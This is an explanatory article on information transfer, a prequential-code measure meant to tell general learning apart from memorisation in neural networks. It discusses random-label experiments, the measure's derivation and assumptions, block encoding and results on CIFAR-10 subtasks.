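# Information transfer measures and random labels: can they separate general knowledge from memorisation?

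## What is memorisation, and what does training on random labels show?

In machine learning, memorisation means that a model has stored the answers to particular training examples rather than learned a rule that also works on new ones. Stored answers and a correct rule produce the same score on the training examples, so a good score there isn't evidence of which the model has. Researchers have therefore looked for measures that count only the learning that applies to new examples. One such measure is information transfer, from *Measuring Information Transfer in Neural Networks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020). It is the number of bits that training saves when the model is used to encode new labelled examples. A natural way to test any such measure is to train a network on random labels, which have nothing to do with the inputs, so there is no rule to learn.

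Most of the networks discussed here are classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns a probability to each class on a fixed list. Its training set consists of inputs labelled with their correct classes. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the correct labels get high probabilities. The test set consists of labelled examples not used in training, and a network generalises to the extent that it does well on them too.

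Suppose a training set labels the numbers 4 and 10 red and the numbers 7 and 13 blue. A lookup table with four rows reproduces these labels, and so does the rule that even numbers are red and odd numbers are blue. The rule also gives a colour for 22, which isn't in the table. If a coin toss decided every number's colour instead, a four-row table could still reproduce the training labels, but nothing learned from them would predict the colour of 22 better than a guess.

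Harutyunyan (2023) notes in *On Information Captured by Neural Networks* that memorisation has many definitions, and takes memorising incorrect labels to be its simplest form. For measurement, it is useful to separate memorised information from general information. Memorised information is what a model stores about particular training labels that does not help to predict new ones. General information is what the model gains from training that does help to predict new examples of a stated task.

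### Loss as a number of bits

Training a classifier normally means lowering its cross-entropy loss, which is also the length of a message. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the labels of some images, and both have the images and the same model. If the model gives the correct label a probability p, a good code needs −log₂ p bits to send it. A label takes 1 bit at a probability of 1/2, 2 bits at 1/4, and only 0.15 bits at 0.9. A uniform guess over ten classes gives each a probability of 1/10, so each label takes 3.32 bits. Overconfidence, which means giving high probability to predictions that are often wrong, makes the message much longer. A correct label to which the model gave a probability of 0.001 takes almost 10 bits, three times as many as under the uniform guess.

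The sum over all n labels is the codelength:

$$L(y_{1:n}\mid x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(y_i\mid x_i)$$

Here the x are the inputs and the y their labels. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, point out that this is exactly the cross-entropy loss, and that a real code achieves it to within one bit for the whole message. (Most training software uses natural logarithms, so its loss must be divided by 0.693 to give bits.) Their baseline is the uniform guess. Encoding the labels this way takes about 199,000 bits for MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and about 166,000 bits for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour training photographs in ten classes such as dogs and aeroplanes.

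A network that has memorised every training label gives each one a probability near 1, so Alice's message shrinks to almost nothing. But Bob can only read the message if he has the trained network, whose weights now contain the labels. The total message length must therefore include the bits needed to send him the network. Sending the weights directly takes far too many bits. One million weights at 32 bits each come to 32 million bits, which Blier and Ollivier put at about 200 times the length of the uniform code for CIFAR-10.

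### The prequential code

One way around this is to send the labels one at a time and train the model along the way. This approach is called *prequential*, short for "predictive sequential". *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) traces the idea to Dawid in 1984 and to Rissanen's earlier work on description length. Alice and Bob start with the same inputs, the same untrained network and the same training procedure, including the random seed. Alice encodes the first label using the untrained network's prediction. Bob decodes it, and both then train their copies on that example, so their networks stay identical. They use the updated networks to encode and decode the second label, then repeat the process for each remaining label.

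Three labels are enough to see the arithmetic. Let the inputs be images of digits, all three of them sevens.

- The untrained network spreads its probability evenly over the ten digits, so the first label costs 3.32 bits.
- After training on that example, the network gives the correct label of the second image a probability of 1/4. Cost: 2 bits.
- After training on both, it gives the third correct label a probability of 1/2. Cost: 1 bit.

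The total is 6.32 bits, against 9.97 for three uniform guesses. The saving of 3.65 bits comes entirely from using earlier labels to predict later ones. If the third image had instead been a 1 that looked like a 7, and the network had given the correct label a probability of only 0.05, that label would have taken 4.32 bits. The total would then have been 9.64 bits, and the saving only 0.33.

In symbols, with θᵢ₋₁ for the weights after training on the first i − 1 labels, the prequential codelength is

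$$L^{\text{preq}}(y_{1:n}\mid x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p_{\theta_{i-1}}(y_i\mid x_i)$$

Alice never sends any weights, because Bob can rebuild them from the labels he has already decoded. She also encodes each label before the network has trained on it, so memorising that label afterwards doesn't shorten the code unless it helps the network predict a later one. This makes the prequential code well suited to separating memorisation from general learning.

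Retraining a network after every label would take too long, so Alice sends the labels in blocks and encodes each block with a network trained on all the earlier ones, as *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes. Blier and Ollivier used this method to encode the MNIST labels in 4,100 bits, 2% of the uniform code's length, and the CIFAR-10 labels in 45,300 bits, or 27%. The code length depends on the training procedure as well as the data. Large networks can overfit the first few blocks and do worse there than a uniform guess. On CIFAR-10, one of Blier and Ollivier's networks encoded new labels in fewer bits than the uniform code after about 1,000 examples, but its total code length didn't fall below the uniform code's until 5,000.

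The ideal behind all such codes is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given string. No program can compute it for every string, so researchers use the length of a practical code, such as the prequential one, instead.

The length of the shortest possible description of a set of labels is usually unknown, but for random labels it is known almost exactly. Blier and Ollivier prove this with a counting argument. There are 10ⁿ ways to give n examples one of ten labels each, and far fewer short programs, so most labellings have no description much shorter than the uniform code's. For CIFAR-10, the uniform code takes roughly 166,000 bits, and with probability above 99.9%, no program can shorten this by more than 11 bits, even if it uses the images.

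### The random-label experiment

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) created this situation with real networks. They replaced every training label in a standard image dataset with a class drawn at random, so one picture of a dog might be labelled "aeroplane" and the next "ship". They then trained the same networks with the same settings on the true and the random labels.

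They used four networks on CIFAR-10, each with between 1.2 and 1.7 million weights. Two were small versions of Inception and AlexNet, convolutional networks that scan an image with learned filters. The other two were multilayer perceptrons, which connect every pixel to every unit of the first layer. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, they used the larger Inception V3. The table gives accuracy in per cent for runs without regularisation, which covers any method that discourages overfitting.

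| Network and dataset | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Inception without batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 82.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
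| Perceptron, one hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

Test accuracy on random labels was bound to be near chance, which is 10% for ten classes and 0.1% for a thousand. The surprise was that the networks fitted the random labels during training without any retuning. Training took longer only by a small constant factor. Regularisation did not reliably prevent the fit. With dropout, which switches off random units during training, and weight decay, which penalises large weights, Inception V3 still fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels, although AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on random CIFAR-10 labels.

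The true-label and random-label runs used the same architecture, number of weights and optimiser. Training accuracy was almost the same in both, but test accuracy collapsed with random labels. Capacity (the range of labellings a network is able to fit) and training error therefore cannot by themselves explain why a network generalises. The 2021 republication, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, argues that any proposed measure of generalisation cannot be a good one if it comes out the same on natural and randomised data.

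Several classical quantities fail that test. Rademacher complexity measures how well a family of models can fit random plus-or-minus labels. For a family that fits them perfectly, it is at its maximum and provides no useful guarantee. Uniform stability measures how much a learning algorithm's output changes when one example is replaced, and it does not depend on how the labels relate to the inputs. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can represent any labelling of n examples with d input values each. For CIFAR-10 at the image size they used, that is about 102,000 weights, less than a tenth of the number in their smallest network.

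Later work accepts this inference. Attri and Guth's *Memorization in image classification* (2026), which studies how memorising networks behave on unseen images, starts from it, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) agrees that expressivity alone does not explain generalisation. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the result counted against the classical account. If the networks had in effect been simple models, they would have had high training error on random labels, but they did not.

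Deep networks are not the only models that can fit their training data perfectly, noise included, and still predict well. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows that simple linear models also do this, which is called benign overfitting. Its explanation is that a very flexible model can generalise if it prefers some solutions without ruling any out. The original experimenters had seen something similar when a kernel method, in effect a linear model on transformed inputs, fitted the MNIST training labels exactly without regularisation and misclassified only 1.2% of the test set.

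The experiment shows what networks can do when the labels follow no rule, but not that they treat real data the same way. A network able to store 50,000 arbitrary labels may still find a rule when one exists, if the rule is easier to learn. Some of the experiment's results suggest this. With only a portion of the CIFAR-10 labels randomised, the networks fitted all of the training labels at every level of corruption, but test error rose gradually towards 90% as corruption increased, so the networks were still learning from the correct labels that remained.

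### Random labels, renamed classes and random pixels

"Randomised data" covers several operations that destroy different kinds of structure in the data. Random labels, in the strict sense, are drawn at random for each example, independently of the input and of the other labels.

Renaming the classes consistently is different from assigning labels at random. Suppose every image of a 3 gets the label 7, every 7 gets the label 2, and so on through the ten digits. All the labels may look wrong, but the rule that connects images to classes is intact. There are 3,628,800 ways to assign ten names to ten classes, so specifying the new names takes about 22 bits, whereas specifying random labels for all of MNIST takes about 199,000. Zhang, Li and colleagues include a dataset of this kind, Shuffled-MNIST, and find that a network already trained on MNIST has little new to learn from it. The phrase "permuted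 labels" is ambiguous, because it can mean either a renaming like this one or shuffling the labels among the examples, which does break their link to the inputs.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues also randomised the inputs. In the shuffled-pixels condition, they applied one fixed rearrangement of the pixels to every image in the training and test sets. This scrambles the layout but preserves the relation between image and label, much as renaming the labels does. The random-pixels condition used a different rearrangement for each image, and a third condition replaced the images with Gaussian noise of matching mean and variance. The networks fitted the data in all three conditions. They started to converge sooner on random pixels and Gaussian noise than on random labels. The researchers suggest this may be because noise images lie further apart than natural images of the same category and are easier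 to distinguish.

The choice between random labels and random pixels affects what a control can establish. Random labels leave the photographs' edges, textures and recurring objects intact, so a network can still learn something about images in general, even though it can't learn the correct label for each image. Random pixels also remove most of what the network could learn about images in general.

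### Simple patterns before noise

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues gave the main early reply in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017). They accepted that networks can fit noise and asked whether networks learn real data in the same way. They trained two-layer perceptrons on MNIST and small AlexNet-style networks on CIFAR-10, with random labels in some runs and random inputs in others.

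If a network stored its examples one by one, no example should be much easier than any other. Arpit and colleagues trained a perceptron from 100 random starting points, each time for a single pass through the data, and recorded how often it got each of 1,000 examples wrong. On real data, it got many examples right almost every time or wrong almost every time. On random inputs, error rates varied between examples about as much as chance would produce. With random labels, they varied much less than on real data but more than chance would produce, which suggests the network was using some shared patterns even there.

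They then measured how strongly the loss later in training depended on each example, in a small experiment with 1,000 shrunken images of digits and a network with two layers of 16 units. Only a minority of the examples had a large influence when the data was real, compared with virtually all of them when it was random. The time needed to reach 100% training accuracy also grew much faster with dataset size when the data contained noise. Noise takes longer because the network has to learn each new piece from scratch, whereas it can partly reuse what it learned from earlier sevens to fit a new picture of a 7.

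To follow complexity during training, they used the critical sample ratio, the share of images whose predicted class flips under some tiny change of at most 0.3 per pixel on a scale of 0 to 255. A high ratio means the boundaries between predicted classes run close to many images, as they must if the network has created small separate regions to fit arbitrary labels. The ratio rose during training on every dataset and was higher for networks trained on noise.

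The most persuasive result comes from mixed data, where both kinds of learning happen in one run. Arpit and colleagues randomised between 20% and 80% of the training labels and tracked accuracy on validation images with correct labels. The network learned the general patterns before the exceptions. Validation accuracy peaked before training accuracy became high, then fell as the network fitted the random labels and the critical sample ratio climbed steeply.

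They also qualified what the earlier experiment had suggested about regularisation. Dropout, especially when combined with training on deliberately perturbed images, limited how well networks fit random labels, with little or no loss of validation accuracy on real CIFAR-10.

These measurements are good evidence that networks do not treat real data as a list of unrelated facts, but weaker evidence about how much networks memorise. Arpit and colleagues give no formal definition of memorisation and identify it with the behaviour of networks trained on noise, so a difference in behaviour shows only that networks do not need to store real data in the same way or to the same extent. On a clean dataset, a network could learn the rule early and then store the odd examples one by one, and its validation accuracy might not drop. An algorithm can also predict well by storing examples. Arpit and colleagues'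 own paradigm of a memorising algorithm is k-nearest neighbours, which keeps every training example and labels a new input after the most similar ones, so it predicts well wherever similar inputs share a label.

The patterns a network learns first are not necessarily general either. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) cite Arpit and colleagues for the well-documented preference for simple functions, but stress that the simple function is sometimes a shortcut. In a set of bird photographs where water birds mostly appear over water, the background is easier to learn than the bird. A classifier that relies on the background does well on new photographs from the same collection but fails on water birds photographed on land.

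## How is information transfer defined and computed?

Zhang, Li and colleagues derive information transfer from Kolmogorov complexity. They start with all the information in a trained model, subtract the part it memorised, and replace the remainder with measurable codelengths. In their notation, K(A) is the Kolmogorov complexity of A, K(A, B) is that of A and B together, and K(A | B) is the length of the shortest program that outputs A given B as input.

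### From total information to general information

Let M be the trained model and D the labels of its training set. Everyone has the inputs, so only the labels need describing. The information in the model is then

$$K(M) = K(M,D) - K(D\mid M)$$

This is the cost of describing the model and the labels together, minus the cost of describing the labels to someone who already has the model. Since Bob can rebuild M from the untrained network θ₀ and D, describing both takes no more bits than describing D alone. The prequential codelength of the training labels can therefore stand in for K(M, D), and the codelength of the same labels under the finished model can stand in for K(D | M):

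$$K(M) \approx L^{\text{preq}}_{\theta_0}(y_{1:n}\mid x_{1:n}) + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p_M(y_i\mid x_i)$$

The right-hand side is the prequential regret. In the earlier example of three sevens, the prequential code took 6.32 bits. If the finished network gives each of the three correct labels a probability of 0.9, encoding the labels with that network takes 0.46 bits, so the regret is 6.32 − 0.46 = 5.86 bits.

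Blier and Ollivier interpret this difference as the information in the trained model, as do Voita and Titov (2020) in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. Yang and colleagues later proved that it is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights. Zhang and colleagues object that it includes memorised information. Suppose two networks predict new images equally well, but one trained for longer and memorised the odd labels in its training set. That network can encode the training labels in fewer bits, so its estimated K(M) is higher, although it has learned nothing more that applies to new images. With random labels, all of the estimate is memorised information. A network that fits the random CIFAR-10 labels with high confidence would have an estimated K(M) of about 166,000 bits or more.

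To remove the memorised part, Zhang and colleagues bring in a second set of labelled examples, D*, from the same task but with no examples in common with D. Someone who has D* can already work out the task's general patterns. What they would still need in order to describe M is whatever M holds about its own training set in particular. The general information is therefore

$$K(M) - K(M\mid D^*)$$

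The subtraction is exact only if D* is infinitely large. A small D* doesn't reveal all the general patterns, so K(M | D*) still includes some of them, and the subtraction removes too much.

Estimating K(M | D*) directly would require an efficient way to describe a network's weights, which is the problem the prequential code avoids. But there are two ways to describe M and D* together. One can describe M first and then D* with its help, or D* first and then M:

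$$K(M) + K(D^*\mid M) = K(M,D^*) = K(D^*) + K(M\mid D^*)$$

Rearranging gives

$$K(M) - K(M\mid D^*) = K(D^*) - K(D^*\mid M)$$

The left side is how much D* helps to describe the model, and the right side is how much the model helps to describe D*. If the model takes 900 bits alone and 600 with the help of D*, they share 300 bits, so a D* that takes 1,200 bits alone takes 900 with the help of the model. (The equality is not perfect. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), which uses the same symmetry to estimate K(M), notes that it holds up to constant terms.)

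Both terms on the right are descriptions of labels, and the prequential code can supply those. Information transfer is the resulting estimate for a coding set of k fresh labelled examples:

$$L_{IT}^{k}(M) = L^{\text{preq}}_{\theta_0}(y_{1:k}\mid x_{1:k}) - L^{\text{preq}}_{M}(y_{1:k}\mid x_{1:k})$$

In practice, the measurement has four steps.

1. Train the network θ₀ on the training set to obtain M.
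2. Encode the labels of the coding set prequentially, starting from θ₀.
3. Encode the same labels in the same way, starting from M.
4. Subtract the second codelength from the first.

The network keeps learning from the coding set in both runs, so the measure gives the number of bits that the earlier training saves. It is negative if the trained network needs more bits than the untrained one. If the coding set comes from a different task, the measure gives the information M has about that task.

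A practical code can't be much shorter than the shortest program, so each codelength overestimates the quantity it replaces. The difference between two overestimates can be too high or too low. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that theory does not guarantee a good approximation and rely on experiments to show that theirs is useful.

### One fresh label or very many

With k = 1, the network never gets to train on the coding set. The measure compares the cost of a single label under θ₀ and under M. Averaged over fresh examples, that is the drop in validation loss, the ordinary loss on labelled data kept out of training:

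$$\mathbb{E}\left[L_{IT}^{1}(M)\right] = \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(\theta_0) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(M)$$

If fresh labels cost 3.32 bits each before training and 0.8 bits afterwards, the expected transfer is 2.52 bits.

For very large k, Zhang and colleagues derive an upper bound that depends only on the training set of n labels:

$$L_{IT}^{\infty}(M) \le -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p_{\theta_{i-1}}(y_i\mid x_i) + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p_{\text{oracle}}(y_i\mid x_i)$$

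The oracle is the model that the network would become with enough data. The measured transfer is at most the prequential codelength of the training labels minus their codelength under the oracle. If the training labels take 10,000 bits to send prequentially and would take 4,000 under the oracle, the transfer can't exceed 6,000 bits with any coding set. The other 4,000 bits are the part of the labels that even the oracle can't predict.

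The proof imagines sending both sets of labels in one message.

- Starting from θ₀, Alice sends the coding set and then the training set. By the time she reaches the training set, her network has learned from the coding set, but it can't on average predict better than the oracle. The coding set's own cost is therefore at most the cost of the whole message minus the training set's cost under the oracle.
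- Alice now sends the training set first and the coding set second. The proof assumes that the total cost stays the same.
- After the training set, Alice's network is M. Sending the coding set then costs no more than it does in the run that starts from M.

Subtracting the codelength of that run gives the bound. If the network converges to the oracle, and if continuing the message takes as many bits as starting a new one from M, the inequalities become equalities and the transfer approaches the bound as k grows.

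The bound has the same form as surplus description length. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) defines this measure as the number of extra bits needed to encode the labels using a learner's predictions instead of the true label probabilities, summed over an infinite sequence of examples.

Zhang and colleagues give the same bound for the theoretical quantity K(M) − K(M | D*). Their proof also assumes that the training labels' codelength under the oracle is the length of their shortest possible description. If the labels follow a rule that the network's architecture can't represent, a shorter description exists and the proof fails.

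### When the assumptions fail

The limit depends on two assumptions that Zhang and colleagues state: convergence to the oracle and independence of coding order. They also state, without proof, that information transfer rises with k.

For some simple predictors, the total code length doesn't depend on the order of the data. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) gives the example of predicting each coin toss from the counts so far, after adding half a head and half a tail. For heads, heads, tails, this gives the outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 3/4 and 1/6. For tails, heads, heads, it gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2. Both products are 1/16, so either order takes 4 bits.

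A neural network has no such guarantee. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* states that the prequential codelength depends on the order of the examples, but that with random shuffling this dependence adds variance without changing the expected value. Whitney and colleagues warn that the variance can be large when the evaluation set is small. So the assumption is reasonable on average if the training and coding sets are random samples from the same task, and repeating the measurement with several orders reduces the error. The assumption is much less safe when the two sets come from different tasks, because learning the first task may help with the second more than learning the second helps with the first.

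Convergence can fail because networks with different starting weights may settle at different levels of performance. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained an 18-layer network on half of their CIFAR-10 training data, then on all of it. They compared it with a network trained on all the data from random weights. With plain gradient descent, the network trained in two stages reached 51.7% validation accuracy and the other reached 56.2%. With the Adam optimiser, the figures were 74.4% and 78.0%. Both networks fitted the training data equally well. Two-stage training barely affected logistic regression, whose loss has no separate local minima. It reached 39.6% with two-stage training and 40.5% without.

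The upper bound still holds, because if M is a poor place to continue from, the coding set takes more bits to encode in the run that starts from M, and the transfer falls further below the bound. The claim that transfer rises with k is less secure. Each further label changes the transfer by the number of bits needed to encode it in the untrained run minus the number needed in the run from M. The transfer rises on average only while the network that started from M still predicts better after both networks have learned from the same fresh labels. If the network that started untrained overtakes it, each additional label reduces the transfer on average.

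Ash and Adams's experiment is only indirect evidence that this happens, because their fresh network had access to all the data, whereas the untrained starting model in an information transfer measurement has no access to the training set. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021) comes closer, comparing language models trained from scratch on Python code with models pretrained on other data. With plentiful Python data, the small pretrained models did worse than models trained from scratch, and they did not catch up even with 10 or 100 times more data than the fresh models needed. The paper calls this *ossification* and adds that better tuning or larger models might avoid it. If such a gap stayed at 0.01 bits per label, every further 1,000 labels would reduce the transfer by 10 bits, with no lower limit.

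*Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers* (2025) also found that pretrained weights gave a higher loss than random ones, on artificial tasks in which a model must learn arbitrary pairings. In *FIRE* (2026), by contrast, a small language model's advantage over a fully reset copy shrank as its pretraining went on, but the reset copy never overtook it. Researchers therefore need to check whether transfer rises with k for each model, by plotting the loss per label in the two runs.

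Training can also do harm from the first label. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* lists several ways it can raise the expected loss on new data, including too high a learning rate, training well past the best stopping point, and memorising at the expense of generalisation. In those cases the transfer can be negative at k = 1 and rise later, as the network recovers on the coding set.

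### Encoding the labels in blocks

Zhang and colleagues make each block of the coding set 1.5 times as large as the one before. The blocks can grow because the loss changes quickly when the network has seen few labels and slowly when it has seen many. If the first block had ten labels, 14 blocks would cover a coding set of 5,000, and the network would be trained 13 times instead of almost 5,000. Blier and Ollivier used blocks that grow faster, retraining at 10, 20, 40 and so on up to 40,960 labels for CIFAR-10, and at powers of two from 8 to 32,768 for MNIST.

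Encoding in blocks overestimates each codelength if the loss falls steadily, because the last label in a block takes as many bits as it would have at the block's start. The loss usually falls faster when the model starts untrained, so the untrained model's codelength is overestimated more and the measured transfer is slightly too high.

With C classes and block ends t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = k, where t₀ = 1, the formula in Zhang and colleagues' appendix is

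$$L^{\text{preq}}(y_{1:k}\mid x_{1:k}) = t_1\log_2 C + \sum_{s=0}^{S-1}-\log_2 p_{\hat\theta_{t_s}}\left(y_{t_s+1:t_{s+1}}\mid x_{t_s+1:t_{s+1}}\right)$$

The first term is the code length of the first block's labels under a uniform code. The sum should cover the remaining blocks, but because it starts at s = 0, it includes labels 2 to t₁ a second time, encoded by a network trained on a single example. Blier and Ollivier's definition also starts at s = 0. But their step-by-step algorithm sends the first block with the uniform code and starts using the network at s = 1, and Voita and Titov's version of the formula also starts at 1, so the zero is almost certainly a notation error. It would matter if someone implemented the formula literally, because a network trained on one example may confidently predict that example's label for every input, and most of the next few labels would then have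 very long codes.

Encoding the first block with a uniform distribution makes sense when compressing a dataset from scratch, because an untrained network can't be expected to predict the labels any better. Information transfer, though, is the difference between two codelengths, and the uniform term appears in both and cancels. The transfer therefore does not reflect how well either starting model predicts the first block's labels, including any overconfident errors. At k = 1 it would always be zero, which contradicts the result that it equals the drop in validation loss. To agree with the definition, each run should encode the first block with its own starting model.

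If the first block has ten labels and there are ten classes, a good model can lose at most 33 bits of credit, which is negligible in a total of several thousand. The penalty that an overconfident model avoids can be arbitrarily large. Grünwald and Roos describe the extreme case of a predictor that gives probability zero to anything it hasn't yet seen. If it has seen only heads, the first tail makes the code infinitely long.

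### A worked example

In a made-up example, a coding set has 475 labels in ten classes, divided into blocks of 100, 150 and 225. Each run uses its own starting model to encode the first block.

| Labels | Untrained start, bits per label | Trained start, bits per label | Bits saved in the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 3.32 | 0.80 | 252 |
| 101–250 | 2.50 | 0.70 | 270 |
| 251–475 | 2.00 | 0.65 | 304 |
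| Total bits | 1,157 | 331 | 826 |

The information transfer is 826 bits. If the first block had been encoded at the uniform rate in both runs, the transfer would be 574 bits, because the 252 bits saved on the first 100 labels would disappear.

An overconfident model shows the opposite error. Suppose it takes 5 bits to encode each label in the first block, but the model then matches the untrained start in the other two. The first block takes 500 bits instead of 332, so the transfer is −168 bits. Using the uniform code for the first block would give a transfer of zero and hide the overconfidence.

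The table also allows a rough estimate of the error from using blocks. If the loss fell in a straight line across each of the first two blocks, the exact code would be shorter than the block code by about 79 bits in the untrained run and 9 in the trained run, so the transfer would be about 70 bits lower.

Zhang and colleagues report most of their results in thousands of nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. One thousand nats is about 1,443 bits.

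### The area between two learning curves

Plotting the codelength per label against the number of labels already sent gives a learning curve. The prequential codelength is the area under this curve, and information transfer is the area between the curves for a model that starts untrained and one that starts trained. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues found that the codelength per label nearly matched the validation loss of a network trained on the same number of examples. The upper bound is the area between the training set's learning curve and a horizontal line at the oracle's loss. Marty and colleagues similarly picture a model's description length as the area between the learning curve and the loss at which it levels off.

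The area between two loss curves can reveal differences that a comparison of final scores would miss. Zhang and colleagues plot two networks that reach about the same loss on CIFAR-10. One had already trained on part of the task and needed far fewer examples to reach that loss, and the area between the curves is 3,070 nats, or about 4,400 bits. But the area combines early and late savings in one number, so a model that is much better at first and slightly worse later can have the same transfer as one with a small, steady advantage.

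The result also depends on k, the number of labels after which the measurement stops. In the worked example, the same model's transfer is 252 bits after 100 labels, 522 after 250 and 826 after 475. Zhang and colleagues therefore fix k at 5,000 for CIFAR-10 and the variants of MNIST, and at 10,000 for their other datasets. This puts models on the same scale, but a different k might rank them in a different order.

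Whitney and colleagues show how the ranking of two learners can reverse as the number of labels grows. The task is to say whether certain digits in a string of zeros and ones add up to an odd or even number. One learner receives the answer directly, but a fixed share of the answers are wrong. The other receives the raw string and has to discover which digits matter. Suppose the strings have 100 digits and one answer in ten is wrong. The first learner needs about 0.47 bits for every label. The second needs about 1 bit per label for the first 100 or so, after which it can solve for the rule and needs almost nothing. The first learner therefore has the shorter code until about 213 labels, when the second overtakes it. A small k favours models with partial knowledge they can use immediately, while a large k gives more weight to whatever helps a model learn the task fully.

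### Why the training procedure matters

Information transfer also depends on how the network trains on the coding set. The first few blocks take many bits to encode, so Blier and Ollivier tried *switching*, which encodes each block with whichever of several models does best on it. Sending the choice of model takes only a few extra bits. Switching reduced their CIFAR-10 codelength from 45,300 bits to 34,600. Using a single network and choosing only how long to train it on each block gave 34,900.

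Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, measured the effect of individual training techniques. One of their networks encoded the CIFAR-10 labels in 32,400 nats with none of the techniques and 23,300 with all of them, a reduction of 28% with the same data and almost the same architecture. Standardising the weights of the network's filters gave the largest single reduction, 5,900 nats. Calibration, which targets overconfidence directly, learns one number that scales the network's outputs so that its predicted probabilities better match how often it is right. On its own, this saved 600 nats.

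Zhang and colleagues instead limit overfitting by early stopping, which ends training when the loss on a validation set stops improving. The result is a real code only if Bob also has the validation labels, either because Alice has already sent them, as in one of Bornschein and colleagues' methods, or because both had them in advance.

A better training procedure shortens both codes, but it may shorten the untrained model's code more, because that model has more to learn. In the worked example, if a better optimiser reduced the untrained model's code lengths in the second and third blocks to 2.0 and 1.5 bits per label and left the trained model's unchanged, the transfer would fall from 826 bits to 638, even though M had learned the same things. Published values are therefore comparable only if the architecture, optimiser, stopping rule and k are the same.

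Information transfer measures only what training adds to the starting model, θ₀. If θ₀ already performs the task well, M can be an excellent classifier and still have a transfer near zero. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues start from a network already trained on MNIST to see how much new information another dataset contains.

The *information advantage* of a trained model M over a trained reference model M_r is defined as the transfer of M minus the transfer of M_r. It is computed as the reference model's codelength minus M's, which matches the definition only if both models have the same untrained codelength, so that it cancels. The untrained codelengths generally differ when the architectures do, as in the comparison of AlexNet with the deeper VGG11. The result then still shows which pretrained model encodes the labels in fewer bits, but it mixes what each model learned in pretraining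 with how quickly its architecture learns the new task.

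## Does information transfer grow with the structure there is to learn?

A measure that always returned zero would be correct on random labels, so near-zero transfer there is informative only if transfer is larger when the data has more structure to learn. All the direct evidence that it is larger comes from the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues. Later papers that build on it use parts of its method or study the same questions with other measures, but don't repeat its experiments.

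### Text with a known amount of structure

Zhang and colleagues first tested the measure on artificial text generated by two-word language models, in which each word's probability depends only on the word before. In such a text, "tea" might follow "green" 60% of the time. They controlled how much there was to learn by changing how many word pairs had independently drawn probabilities. They trained LSTMs (networks that read text one word at a time and carry a summary forward) until the loss stopped falling. Transfer rose roughly linearly with the known amount of information (correlation of about 0.98).

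This is their only test with a known right answer, because the experimenters wrote the rules that produced the data. By contrast, nobody knows how many bits it takes to tell cats from dogs in photographs.

The word pairs in this test are arbitrary. Nothing about "green" implies "tea", so the network has to store the pairs much like a list. They still count as general information because the same pairs turn up in new text. Storing them can therefore help with new examples, just as learning a rule can.

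A correlation of 0.98 is strong evidence that transfer tracks the amount of structure, but not that it gives the right number of bits. A measure that returned half the true value every time would have the same correlation. The test also covers only one kind of structure, which an LSTM can represent easily, so it doesn't show what happens when the data has structure the network is unlikely to find.

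### More training examples

Transfer should also grow as a network trains on more examples from the same dataset. On several datasets, Zhang and colleagues found that after a short initial phase, transfer rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training examples, then levelled off. During the middle phase, going from 1,000 to 2,000 examples adds about as much transfer as going from 10,000 to 20,000. They attribute the levelling off to the network having little left to learn. But a fixed coding set also limits transfer, because training can't save more bits than the untrained network uses to encode that set's labels.

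Growth looks different when information is measured without a fixed coding set. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) applies the prequential regret, which estimates all the information in a model, to the Pythia family of language models. The estimate grew roughly as the square root of the amount of training text, so four times the text gave about twice the information. The paper cites Zhang and colleagues for the method, but it does not replicate their results, because it uses the prequential regret they started from and not information transfer itself. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* describes this kind of estimate as useful but not rigorous.

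### Splitting CIFAR-10 into smaller tasks

With photographs, the true amount of information is unknown, but the measurements can be checked against each other. CIFAR-10 has four classes of vehicle and six of animal. Zhang and colleagues made three smaller tasks from it: telling the vehicles apart, telling the animals apart, and deciding whether a picture shows a vehicle or an animal. If transfer measures an amount of information, learning a smaller task first and then CIFAR-10 should give the same total as learning CIFAR-10 directly. The table gives the results in thousands of nats.

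| First task | Transfer from first task | Further transfer from all of CIFAR-10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling vehicles apart | 1.07 | 2.23 | 3.30 |
| Telling animals apart | 2.18 | 1.13 | 3.31 |
| Vehicle or animal | 0.82 | 2.46 | 3.28 |
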